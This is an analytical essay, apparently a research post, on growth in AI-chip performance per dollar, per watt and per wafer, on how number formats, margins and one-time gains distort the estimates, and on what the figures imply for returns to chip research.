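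A longer comparison suggests that the recent growth was not unusual. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is also 49 percent a year over nine years. By this measure, AI chips have improved quickly since 2016, but the rate of improvement has not clearly increased.

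### Why older estimates are lower

The older studies mostly cover graphics processing units (GPUs), which include NVIDIA's AI chips. Epoch AI analysed 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and reviewed earlier work, including Bergal's 2019 estimates. The last row shows the study of chips sold.

| Chips covered | How speed is counted | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Growth per year |
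|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal's GPUs | 32-bit | 4.4 years | 17% |
| Bergal's GPUs | 16-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
| Bergal's GPUs | 16-bit, fused multiply-add | 1.8 years | 47% |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 33% |
| The best of these in each month | 32-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
| 26 of these used in AI research | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 40% |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | bit-operations | 1.7 years | 49% |

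A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in one step, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Bergal's growth rate is almost three times as high when counting only fused multiply-adds as when counting 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI doubts the 47 percent figure because it thinks the figure rests on only nine data points.

Narrower number formats alone do not seem to explain the faster growth. Among the 91 GPUs in Epoch AI's data with both prices and 16-bit speeds, performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, which is not significantly different from the 32-bit result. Circuits built to multiply matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, made a bigger difference. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that raw operations per second had increased by about 20 percent a year, with further gains from tensor cores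 and narrower formats. A 32-bit series leaves out most of those further gains.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which chips are included. The 470 GPUs include many that nobody bought for AI, and each model counts equally regardless of how many units were sold. The 26 GPUs that AI researchers used improved faster, at 40 percent a year, but Epoch AI warned that this might only mean that laboratories had started buying better GPUs. The study of chips sold has a similar weakness because changes in what people buy also affect its results.

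The last difference is in how the estimates measure prices. Epoch AI's earlier figure for leading AI chips was growth of 30 percent a year. For its chart of leading hardware, it divided the release price of an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs by eight and adjusted the result with a producer price index for the data industry. The newer study uses consumer prices and covers only the chip or the module it comes on. Including the server raises the measured price of every GPU, but it slows measured growth only if the rest of the server has become a larger share of the total price. Release prices also leave out later price cuts, such as the H100's.

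Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now gives a headline figure of 49 percent a year for growth in chip performance per dollar. Someone comparing it with an older figure of 30 or 33 percent could conclude that progress has sped up by half. If research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, as it did from 1971 to 2014, the growth rates in the table would give an r between 2.3 and 5.9, but the research behind AI chips has not grown at that rate.

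### Five answers for the same two chips

The GB300's speed advantage over the H100 depends heavily on which operations are counted. NVIDIA rates the GB300 at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, without sparsity. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has no 4-bit mode. Epoch AI's scores imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, and the last column uses that ratio.

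| Measure of speed | GB300 speed relative to H100 | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 8-bit operations | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Bit-operations, best format on each chip | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Operations in the narrowest format on each chip | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Estimated capacity for running AI agents | 25 | 15 |

Measured in 32-bit operations, a dollar buys less computation than it did before. Epoch AI lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the H200, which uses the same die as the H100, and 80 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. NVIDIA has put its effort into other number formats, so the decline mostly shows that 32-bit arithmetic has become a poor measure of an AI chip.

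Multiplying speed by bit width cancels out a change of format only when halving the width doubles the speed, as on the H100. But the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is 50 percent higher at 4 bits. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead would lower Epoch AI's growth rate from 49 to about 40 percent a year, and the GB300 would give slightly less performance per dollar than the older GB200.

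The right way to count operations depends on the job, so no single conversion between number formats suits all jobs. If a model works equally well with 4-bit numbers, its owner benefits from every extra operation, and even the bit-operation count understates the gain. A training run that needs 16-bit numbers gets no benefit from a chip's 4-bit speed.

### How much of the gap between chips is profit?

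Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the two chips differently. For NVIDIA's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit. For Google's and Amazon's chips, which are designed mainly for the companies' own data centres, it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI says this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

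The effect could be large enough to reverse the ranking. NVIDIA's gross margin on the B200 is about 80 percent, so the chip costs about a fifth of its price to produce. If the same is true of the GB300, pricing it at production cost would raise its score from 2.3 to about 12, twice the TPU's score. That comparison would unfairly favor the GB300, because Google's cost for the TPU includes its partners' profits. Still, the gap in the table is weak evidence of whose technology is better.

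Margins affect the growth rate much less. Using only the five NVIDIA rows that Epoch AI reports separately (the A100, H100, H20, GB200 and GB300) gives growth of 48 percent a year instead of 49. NVIDIA received most of the money throughout, so the cheaper chips had little influence on the trend. But if NVIDIA's own margin fell from 80 to 60 percent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double without any improvement in the chip.

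Tests on real models give some idea of how AI chips compare after accounting for price. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 when running one large open model at 8 bits. *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in a test with AI agents, though the NVIDIA system started responding sooner. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) attributes Trainium3's advantage partly to Amazon's very cheap supply chain and partly to the chip's design, but does not say how much each contributes. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, so researchers may soon be able to compare market prices directly.

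### Peak speed and useful work

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough to keep its circuits busy. When a language model writes text, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled about every four.

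Peak FLOP/s does not measure memory bandwidth, which matters to anyone who runs large models. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200, a gain of 43 percent on the same logic die with the same peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI's price-performance study combines the two chips and uses the H100's specifications for both, so the improvement does not appear in the trend.

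Epoch AI now has an index meant to fix this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. The index covers inference, which means running a trained model, for agents that work through long tasks in many steps. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for this work but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, as shown in the last row of the table above.

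The figure of 25 comes from a model of typical workloads, and part of it is due to the system around the chip. By the same index, identical Blackwell Ultra chips each have 1.9 times as much capacity when 72 of them are linked together as when they are in groups of eight. Buyers have to pay for the extra links, which a price for the chip alone may not include.

The gap is also growing across the industry. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Since the same money paid for both, the growth factor for agent-running capacity per dollar must have been about 1.8 times that for 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar. On this evidence, FLOP per dollar has recently understated progress for one important use of AI chips.

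Useful work is harder to measure than peak speed, however, because it depends on how people run the system. Nexithon Technologies gives test results for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, a system produced about 48,900 tokens (pieces of text) per second in total, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced about 800 in total, or 161 for each user. Either result could serve as the system's speed, but total output is about 61 times higher in the first test, and output per user is about five times higher in the second.

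Software and storage can also raise the figure. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, eight B300 chips produced 3.7 times as much text per hour once they could save earlier work in shared storage instead of repeating it. WEKA has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher who used useful work as the output metric would count this gain as progress in chips unless they held everything except the chips fixed.

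### Koomey's law and its slowdown

The record of computers' energy efficiency goes back further than AI chips. The engineer Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a trend now called Koomey's law. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of 2.7 years since then. Growth therefore slowed from 59 to 29 percent a year, around the time smaller transistors stopped bringing lower voltages.

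In continuous terms, growth slowed from 46 to 26 percent. If those rates applied in 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell about 32-fold by this metric, compared with 18-fold for transistor counts.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has since improved faster, reversing part of the earlier slowdown. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and Google's TPUs doubled every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40 percent a year in 2026. The older figure for GPUs, measured with 32-bit numbers, was a doubling every 2.7 years, so some of the apparent recovery again comes from number formats and specialized circuits.

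From the H100 to the B200, computation per watt grew more slowly than the trend. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 2.25 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. That is a 1.6-fold gain in about two years, or 26 percent a year. One generation is too little evidence to show that the trend has changed.

All these figures are for the chip alone. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, with the rest going to equipment such as other processors, networks and cooling. At that share, an H100 at peak speed would do about 0.6 trillion operations per joule used by the whole data centre. Better cooling would improve that number without any chip research.

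### Where the energy savings come from

Chips use most of their energy to charge and discharge transistors and wires. The energy for each charge is proportional to the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three-quarters of the energy. For decades, lowering the voltage was therefore the best way to save energy. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and an industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite expects 0.6 volts in the long run, which would save only another 27 percent.

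New transistor shapes stopped leakage from cancelling these savings. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older flat design would leak about 520 watts, three-quarters of an H100's power budget. The same number of finned transistors, which replaced the flat design in the 2010s, would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy because the size of a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth as many transistors as a 16-bit one. Real chips gain less. The B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, four times its 16-bit speed, for the same power. Moving a 4-bit number instead of a 16-bit one saves at most three-quarters of the energy, because it is a quarter as long.

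Specialised circuits help by cutting the overhead around each operation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the chip is devoted to this kind of arithmetic, which still leaves roughly ten times as many transistors as the multiplication needs. Graphics and AI chips reduce this overhead by letting many arithmetic units share control circuits, which limits the kinds of work they can do.

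Moving data now uses the most energy in AI chips. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), moving one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a single 16-bit number from external memory thus uses over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. Chips are efficient only because they reuse each number many times after fetching it. Even at peak speed, the H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation, so arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the energy.

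### How close are chips to the limit?

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. They treat the energy of one operation as the sum of two parts:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part has a floor set by thermodynamics. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least a few billionths of a trillionth of a joule, and a transistor needs 10 to 100 times more to be reliable. Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation involves at least 30 switches and perhaps as many as 3,000, with one wire to charge for each. For the other quantities they use these ranges:

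| Quantity | Typical value today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance | 200 picofarads per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nanometres | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The central result is 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Since they expect a 16-bit operation to take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, this equals about 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

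One standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate also leaves out external memory access, because it uses wire lengths for the arithmetic unit alone. Real AI work moves a lot of data, so the limit for a conventional chip doing that work is probably lower.

Since 2023, chips have moved closer to the energy-efficiency limit if their 16-bit performance is converted to 4-bit operations. By this estimate, the B200 is about 130-fold below the limit, compared with 207-fold for the H100. Measured directly in 4-bit operations, however, the B200 is about 520-fold below. The figures differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that going from 16 to 4 bits would cut energy per operation by a factor of 16, but on the B200 the reduction is only a factor of four. If efficiency kept growing by 40 percent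 a year from the B200's level, chips would reach the limit in about 14 years on the first figure and 19 on the second.

Some designers hope to avoid the limit by changing the kind of chip. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which would mean doubling efficiency every year. It proposes stacking memory and logic in three dimensions and computing inside the memory, so that data travels less. Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes computing in memory, analogue chips, and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of losing it as heat. The 1,000-fold goal also counts savings from better AI models, so chips would not have to deliver the whole improvement.

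For conventional chips, 130-fold and 520-fold are seven and nine doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. A value of r estimated from past growth in FLOP per watt can't hold all the way to the limit, because near the limit even a lot more research would bring little improvement. The same limit eventually applies to FLOP per dollar, since users would have to pay for electricity even if chips were free.

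## How far apart are the estimates when each metric is paired with the research behind it?

Where output and research can be roughly matched, r is between about 2 and 4 for the years before 2015. If research effort had instead grown by 6.8 percent a year behind every metric, r would range from zero for transistors per dollar after 2012 to almost 7 for processor speed in the late 1990s. But different firms do the research behind different metrics, and their budgets have grown at different rates.

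### One research series for every metric

The table divides each metric's growth rate by 6.8 percent. The growth rates are continuous, and most come from estimates already described, but three are new. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on astrophysics software, estimates that single-core speed has doubled about every eight years since 2008. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that 8-bit computing speed per dollar of hardware grew 37 percent a year, compounded. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured memory bandwidth per dollar, without adjusting for inflation.

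| Metric | What the growth rate covers | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Processors, 1971–2014 | 35% | 5.1 |
| Transistor density | Intel logic, 2007–2014 | 35% | 5.1 |
| Transistor density | TSMC logic, 2018–2025 | 14% | 2.1 |
| Transistors per dollar | Intel's production costs, 2002–2014 | 18% | 2.7 |
| Transistors per dollar | Flat dollar price after 2012 | 0% | 0 |
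| Single-thread performance | Intel desktop processors, 1995–2000 | 46% | 6.8 |
| Single-thread performance | Processors since 2008 | 8% | 1.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | AI supercomputers, 8-bit, 2021–2025 | 31% | 4.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | AI chips sold, bit-operations, after inflation, 2023–2025 | 40% | 5.9 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 7.5% | 1.1 |
| FLOP per watt | Leading AI chips | 34% | 4.9 |

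These values of r are only illustrative, because 6.8 percent is an average for 1971 to 2014, while the metrics cover different periods, several of which include years after 2014. The choice of years can also matter as much as the choice of metric. Single-thread performance gives both the highest r in the table and one of the lowest, depending on the years used.

The estimate of r also depends heavily on number format. In the data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, speed per dollar grew at a compound rate of 41 percent a year at 16 bits and 31 percent at 32 bits, which gives an r of 5.0 and 4.0 respectively. At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations need, it grew by only 5 percent a year on GPUs with few 64-bit units, because NVIDIA had given the space to other formats. That rate gives an r of 0.7.

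### Whose research is it?

Transistor density depends mainly on the work of foundries and toolmakers. FLOP per dollar depends on that work and on chip design, packaging, memory, the scale of production and the seller's profit margin. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the manufacturing process, packaging, circuits for matrix arithmetic and shorter number formats as sources of progress, and argues that better processes alone can no longer keep up with demand.

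Bloom and colleagues built their research series to pair with transistor counts, and Nintil questioned why it leaves out NVIDIA. Dividing the growth in NVIDIA's FLOP per dollar by a research series that omits NVIDIA would credit other firms with the work of NVIDIA's designers.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose transistors per dollar grow by 10 percent a year and FLOP/s per transistor by 30 percent, so that FLOP per dollar grows by 40 percent. Manufacturing research grows by 10 percent a year and design research by 20 percent. The two kinds of research are the same size, so total research grows by 15 percent.

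| Output | Research counted | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | Manufacturing | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 |
| FLOP/s per transistor | Design | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | Manufacturing only | 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 |
| Transistors per dollar | Both | 10 ÷ 15 = 0.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | Both | 40 ÷ 15 = 2.7 |

In this example, pairing a broad output with narrow research overstates r, at 4.0, while pairing a narrow output with broad research understates it, at 0.7 instead of 1.0. The second estimate is too low only because design research grew faster than manufacturing research. If design research had grown more slowly than manufacturing research, including it would have raised r.

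Even the matched figure of 2.7 is higher than either 1.0 or 1.5. The gains multiply, so doubling both kinds of research would bring one doubling of transistors per dollar and 1.5 doublings of FLOP/s per transistor, or 2.5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The ratio gives 2.7 rather than 2.5 because the two research budgets grow at different rates. A high r for FLOP per dollar therefore describes the return when both kinds of research expand together, whereas doubling the number of chip designers alone would bring only 1.5 doublings.

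AMD is a real example of the mismatch. TSMC now makes AMD's chips, so AMD's accounts leave out most of the research that made its transistors smaller. By Nintil's figures, AMD's research spending rose 2.4-fold between 1996 and 2015, or about 1.3-fold after dividing by the skilled wage. That is little more than 1 percent a year, so if AMD's transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year, pairing the two would put r close to 30.

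### Counting only the manufacturers

Nintil's recalculation instead leaves out the designers. Between 1995 and 2015, research spending at TSMC and the toolmakers rose 15.6-fold, and their research effort rose 8.1-fold, or 10.5 percent a year. Using that growth rate lowers r from 5.1 to 3.3. For research productivity to stay constant, spending would have had to rise only as fast as wages, reaching about an eighth of the firms' actual 2015 spending.

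Nintil reports nearly the same rise in effort, 8.3-fold, after dividing by consumer prices instead of wages. But it mistakenly divides by 1.8, even though it gives inflation over the period as 55.5 percent. Dividing by 1.555 gives a ten-fold rise and an r of about 3. Wages are the better choice because the aim is to count researchers.

Transistor count also rises when designers use bigger dies, so density is a better measure of these firms' output. The next table uses density and adds an estimate for Intel, which both designs and makes its processors. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, or about 3.6-fold after dividing by the wage. Flamm's growth rates for one integer task average about 25 percent a year over that period.

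| Output | Growth | Research counted | Growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | 35% | TSMC and toolmakers, 1995–2015 | 10.5% | 3.3 |
| Density, Intel's average transistor, 2002–2012 | 24% | TSMC and toolmakers, 1995–2015 | 10.5% | 2.3 |
| Single-thread performance, Intel, 1996–2015 | 25% | Intel, 1996–2015 | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| Density, TSMC logic, 2018–2025 | 14% | TSMC and toolmakers, if growth continued | 10.5% | 1.3 |

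The pairings are still rough. Intel's own research, as well as the toolmakers', contributed to the density of its transistors, and Intel's budget paid for much besides faster processors. But the three estimates for the years up to 2015 are much closer together than the estimates in the first table, partly because they cover similar years, before density growth slowed. The estimate in the last row, which uses recent density, is well below the others.

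A research series to match FLOP per dollar would have to add up research at NVIDIA and other chip designers, foundries, toolmakers, and makers of memory and packaging. If that total grew by 10.5 percent a year, the 40 percent annual growth in computation per dollar would give an r of 3.8. At 20 percent a year, r would be 2.0, and it would fall to 1 only if research effort had also grown by 40 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

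### Where a thousand-fold speed-up came from

Another approach is to split the output so that each part can be matched with its own research. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023), did this for a roughly thousand-fold rise in the speed at which a single NVIDIA chip can run neural networks. Speed rose from 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100 in about ten years.

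The gains multiply, so the shares below come from their logarithms. The last column divides each source's yearly growth by 6.8 percent.

| Source | Gain | Share of growth | Growth per year | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32 bits to 8 | 16-fold | 40% | 28% | 4.1 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 37% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5-fold | 13% | 9% | 1.3 |
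| Sparsity | 2-fold | 10% | 7% | 1.0 |
| All four | 1,000-fold | 100% | 69% | 10.2 |

Complex instructions help because a chip spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, however little arithmetic it contains. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An instruction that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead is 20 times as large. An instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with the same overhead.

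By this account, only about an eighth of the growth came from better manufacturing. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* likewise says that an earlier generation of engineers could rely on the physics of smaller, faster chips, whereas each processor now requires new inventions. NVIDIA sells designs, so it has a commercial interest in promoting this view.

Dally's 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing also looks low for a move from 28 to 5 nanometres. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, an article on how much AI chips gain from newer manufacturing, a circuit shrinks to about a fifth of its area and becomes about 2.5 times as fast between 16 and 5 nanometres alone. Dally's figure therefore probably leaves out much of the extra room on the chip. NVIDIA used that room for the units that carry out the complex instructions, and could hardly have fitted so many of them on a 28 nanometre chip.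 Crediting the foundry with the additional transistors would give manufacturing a larger share and design a smaller one.

The thousand-fold increase is in peak speed. The H100's figure of 4,000 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, while the K20X had to use 32-bit numbers. The increase is also not adjusted for price. The launch prices of NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPUs rose by 23 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

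### Transistors or specialisation?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Dally. They used the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip ought to be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided the actual improvement by the improvement this model predicted:

gain from specialisation = total gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

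Specialisation here covers everything besides the hardware budget, including circuit design, software and algorithms.

| Chips | Total gain in speed | Gain from specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, per unit of area | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video decoders | 64-fold | None for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet, an image-recognition network | 24-fold | Up to 6-fold |

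For games, specialisation accounted for at most about a sixth of the growth, whereas in Dally's breakdown everything except manufacturing accounts for seven-eighths. Some of the disagreement comes from how they classify gains. If a newer process lets a designer fit twice as many arithmetic units on a chip, Fuchs and Wentzlaff count the gain as physical.

Gains from specialisation also depend on the age of the application. Engineers had been designing chips for graphics and video for years and had already made the obvious improvements. Chips for neural networks, a newer application, showed the largest gains. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as the field matured.

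Gains from chip design hadn't levelled off by the time of the H100. Its peak 8-bit speed is 3.2 times the A100's, with sparsity on both chips. It has about 1.5 times as many transistors and a clock about 1.3 times as fast, which leaves a gain of roughly 1.7-fold from design. The "wall" in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's "The Accelerator Wall" is the point where transistors stop improving and specialisation has little left to offer. They took 5 nanometres as the last node and projected that GPUs made at that node would run games at most 2.5 times as fast as the best GPUs in their data. Foundries have since moved to 3 and 2 nanometres, so they put the wall too early, but they may well be right that specialised chips still depend on better transistors.

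*Defying Moore* asks how much a newer process would help if the design stayed the same. Its model divides a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, work limited by memory bandwidth and work limited by delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, because the same area holds 6.7 times as many circuits and each runs 2.2 times as fast. But it does nothing for memory bandwidth. For a typical language model, the new running time as a fraction of the old is

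0.64 ÷ 14.5 (arithmetic) + 0.26 ÷ 1 (memory) + 0.10 ÷ 2.6 (delays) ≈ 0.34

The chip is therefore about 2.9 times as fast, not 14.5 times. The gain from 7 to 3 nanometres is only 1.45-fold. TSMC took about five years to make that step, so useful speed grew by 7 percent a year. If research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, r is 1.1.

The gain per dollar is smaller still. By the article's figures, a 3 nanometre wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12 nanometre one, so a dollar spent on silicon buys only about 11 percent more work at 3 nanometres. Between 7 and 3 nanometres, the work per dollar falls by about 6 percent. Both percentages ignore yield and the cost of memory.

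In practice, designers also add faster memory, which makes faster arithmetic worth more. The 2.9-fold figure is what manufacturing research achieves when memory research makes no progress. This complicates any attempt to divide the credit, because how much one group's research achieves depends on what the others have done.

Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, follow up *The Accelerator Wall* by modelling the next eight nodes after 3 nanometres. For chips to keep improving at their past rate under current design approaches, a chip's area would have to grow at least 78-fold and its manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. Spread evenly, the cost would rise by about 80 percent with each node. Performance per chip could then keep growing at its past rate while performance per dollar grew much more slowly, so the same research would appear far more productive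 when measured by performance per chip.

### Gains that can be had only once

Some of these gains cannot continue for long. A 32-bit number can shrink to 16, 8 and then 4 bits, but two more halvings would leave a single bit, and most neural networks would probably stop working before that point. Sparsity doubles a chip's peak speed only once, when the designer adds it. Removing 64-bit units frees space for other circuits, but NVIDIA's B300 has already lost most of them.

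Complex instructions have also delivered most of the energy savings they can. Once an instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and 30 for overhead, removing the overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the clearest example in Bitcoin mining. Miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, then to reprogrammable chips, and finally to chips built only for mining. The best mining chips are about 600,000 times as fast, per unit of area, as the study's baseline processor. Switching to custom chips contributed a factor of about 1,000, and improving those chips contributed the remaining factor of 600, nearly all of it from better transistors.

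Removing one-time gains can lower r a lot. The table again assumes that effort grew by 6.8 percent a year.

| Metric | r with all gains | Gain removed | r without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, AI supercomputers | 6.1 | Changes of number format | 4.5 |
| Energy efficiency, AI supercomputers | 6.1 | Changes of number format | 4.3 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, NVIDIA GPUs | 5.9 | Sparsity | 5.0 |
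| Speed of one NVIDIA chip, Dally's breakdown | 10.2 | Number format and sparsity | 5.1 |

For the supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares each machine's speed in its best available format with its speed at 16 bits.

The effect is even larger for Huang's law, journalists' name for NVIDIA's rapid gains. In the company's 2024 version, peak speed rose from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. That is compound growth of 138 percent a year, which would make r 12.8. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the 2024 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the 2024 chip reaches about 2,250 trillion, which lowers r to 8.8. If the chip's price also rose 23 percent a year, as is typical of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs, r per dollar is about 5.8.

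Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law for this reason, and argue that it is implausible for number formats to keep getting shorter. Their own 16-bit series includes one switch to a shorter format, because it uses 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware.

Removing every one-time gain would be a mistake, though. Each one took research, so taking a gain out of the output while leaving its research in the input makes r too low. Ordinary transistor progress also consists partly of inventions that work only once, such as the switch from flat to finned transistors. A long series of such inventions can look like a steady trend, and r for the series depends on how easily researchers find the next one.

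One of the candidates in Dally's talk is to store the logarithm of each number, so that the chip can multiply by adding. With 4 bits, the worst rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 33 percent for ordinary integers. A small test chip used 4-bit integers with a separate scale for each short group of numbers. It performed 96 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as the H100 does at 8 bits, but it ran at a very low voltage on data that was half zeros, so a commercial chip would gain less.

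Moore faced the same choice in 1975, when he judged that clever layouts could yield little further improvement and lengthened his forecast doubling time from one year to two. Number formats are a similar case today because their limit is easy to see. For a forecast of FLOP per dollar, it makes sense to leave out the gains from number formats and keep the other design gains. With the 16-bit growth rate for AI supercomputers, r is 4.5 if research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, and 2.9 if it grew by 10.5 percent, as it did at TSMC and the toolmakers.

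## Which metric governs whether AI can speed up its own supply of compute?

The right metric depends on what stops AI developers from getting more compute. If they are short of money, chip research helps them by raising FLOP per dollar. If they are short of electricity, it has to raise FLOP per watt. If factories cannot make enough chips, it has to raise computing speed per wafer, which depends partly on transistor density.

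### The limit that runs out first

The compute that a developer can add is the smallest of three amounts:

money × FLOP/s per dollar

power × FLOP/s per watt

wafers × FLOP/s per wafer

The last metric breaks down further:

FLOP/s per wafer = good dies per wafer × transistors per die × FLOP/s per transistor

A hypothetical developer has $3.5 billion to spend on chips, 70 megawatts to run them and an allocation of 2,000 wafers. The table shows how much compute each resource would allow if it were the only limit, with either NVIDIA's H100 or its successor, the B200. The H100 costs $28,000, Epoch AI's figure for 2024. The B200's production cost of $6,400 and NVIDIA's 80 percent margin imply a price of about $32,000. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and a wafer yields 36 good dies of either kind, as in the earlier cost estimate.

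| Limit | H100s | Quintillion FLOP/s | B200s | Quintillion FLOP/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 125,000 | 124 | 109,000 | 246 | 2.0-fold |
| 70 megawatts | 100,000 | 99 | 70,000 | 158 | 1.6-fold |
| 2,000 wafers | 72,000 | 71 | 36,000 | 81 | 1.1-fold |

With H100s, the developer runs out of wafers first, at 72,000 chips. A price cut would save money but add no compute. Doubling the wafers would increase compute by only 39 percent, because power would run out at 100,000 chips.

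Switching from the H100 to the B200 doubles the compute of a developer that is short of money but adds only 14 percent for one that is short of wafers. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, but it needs two dies, each roughly the size of the H100's.

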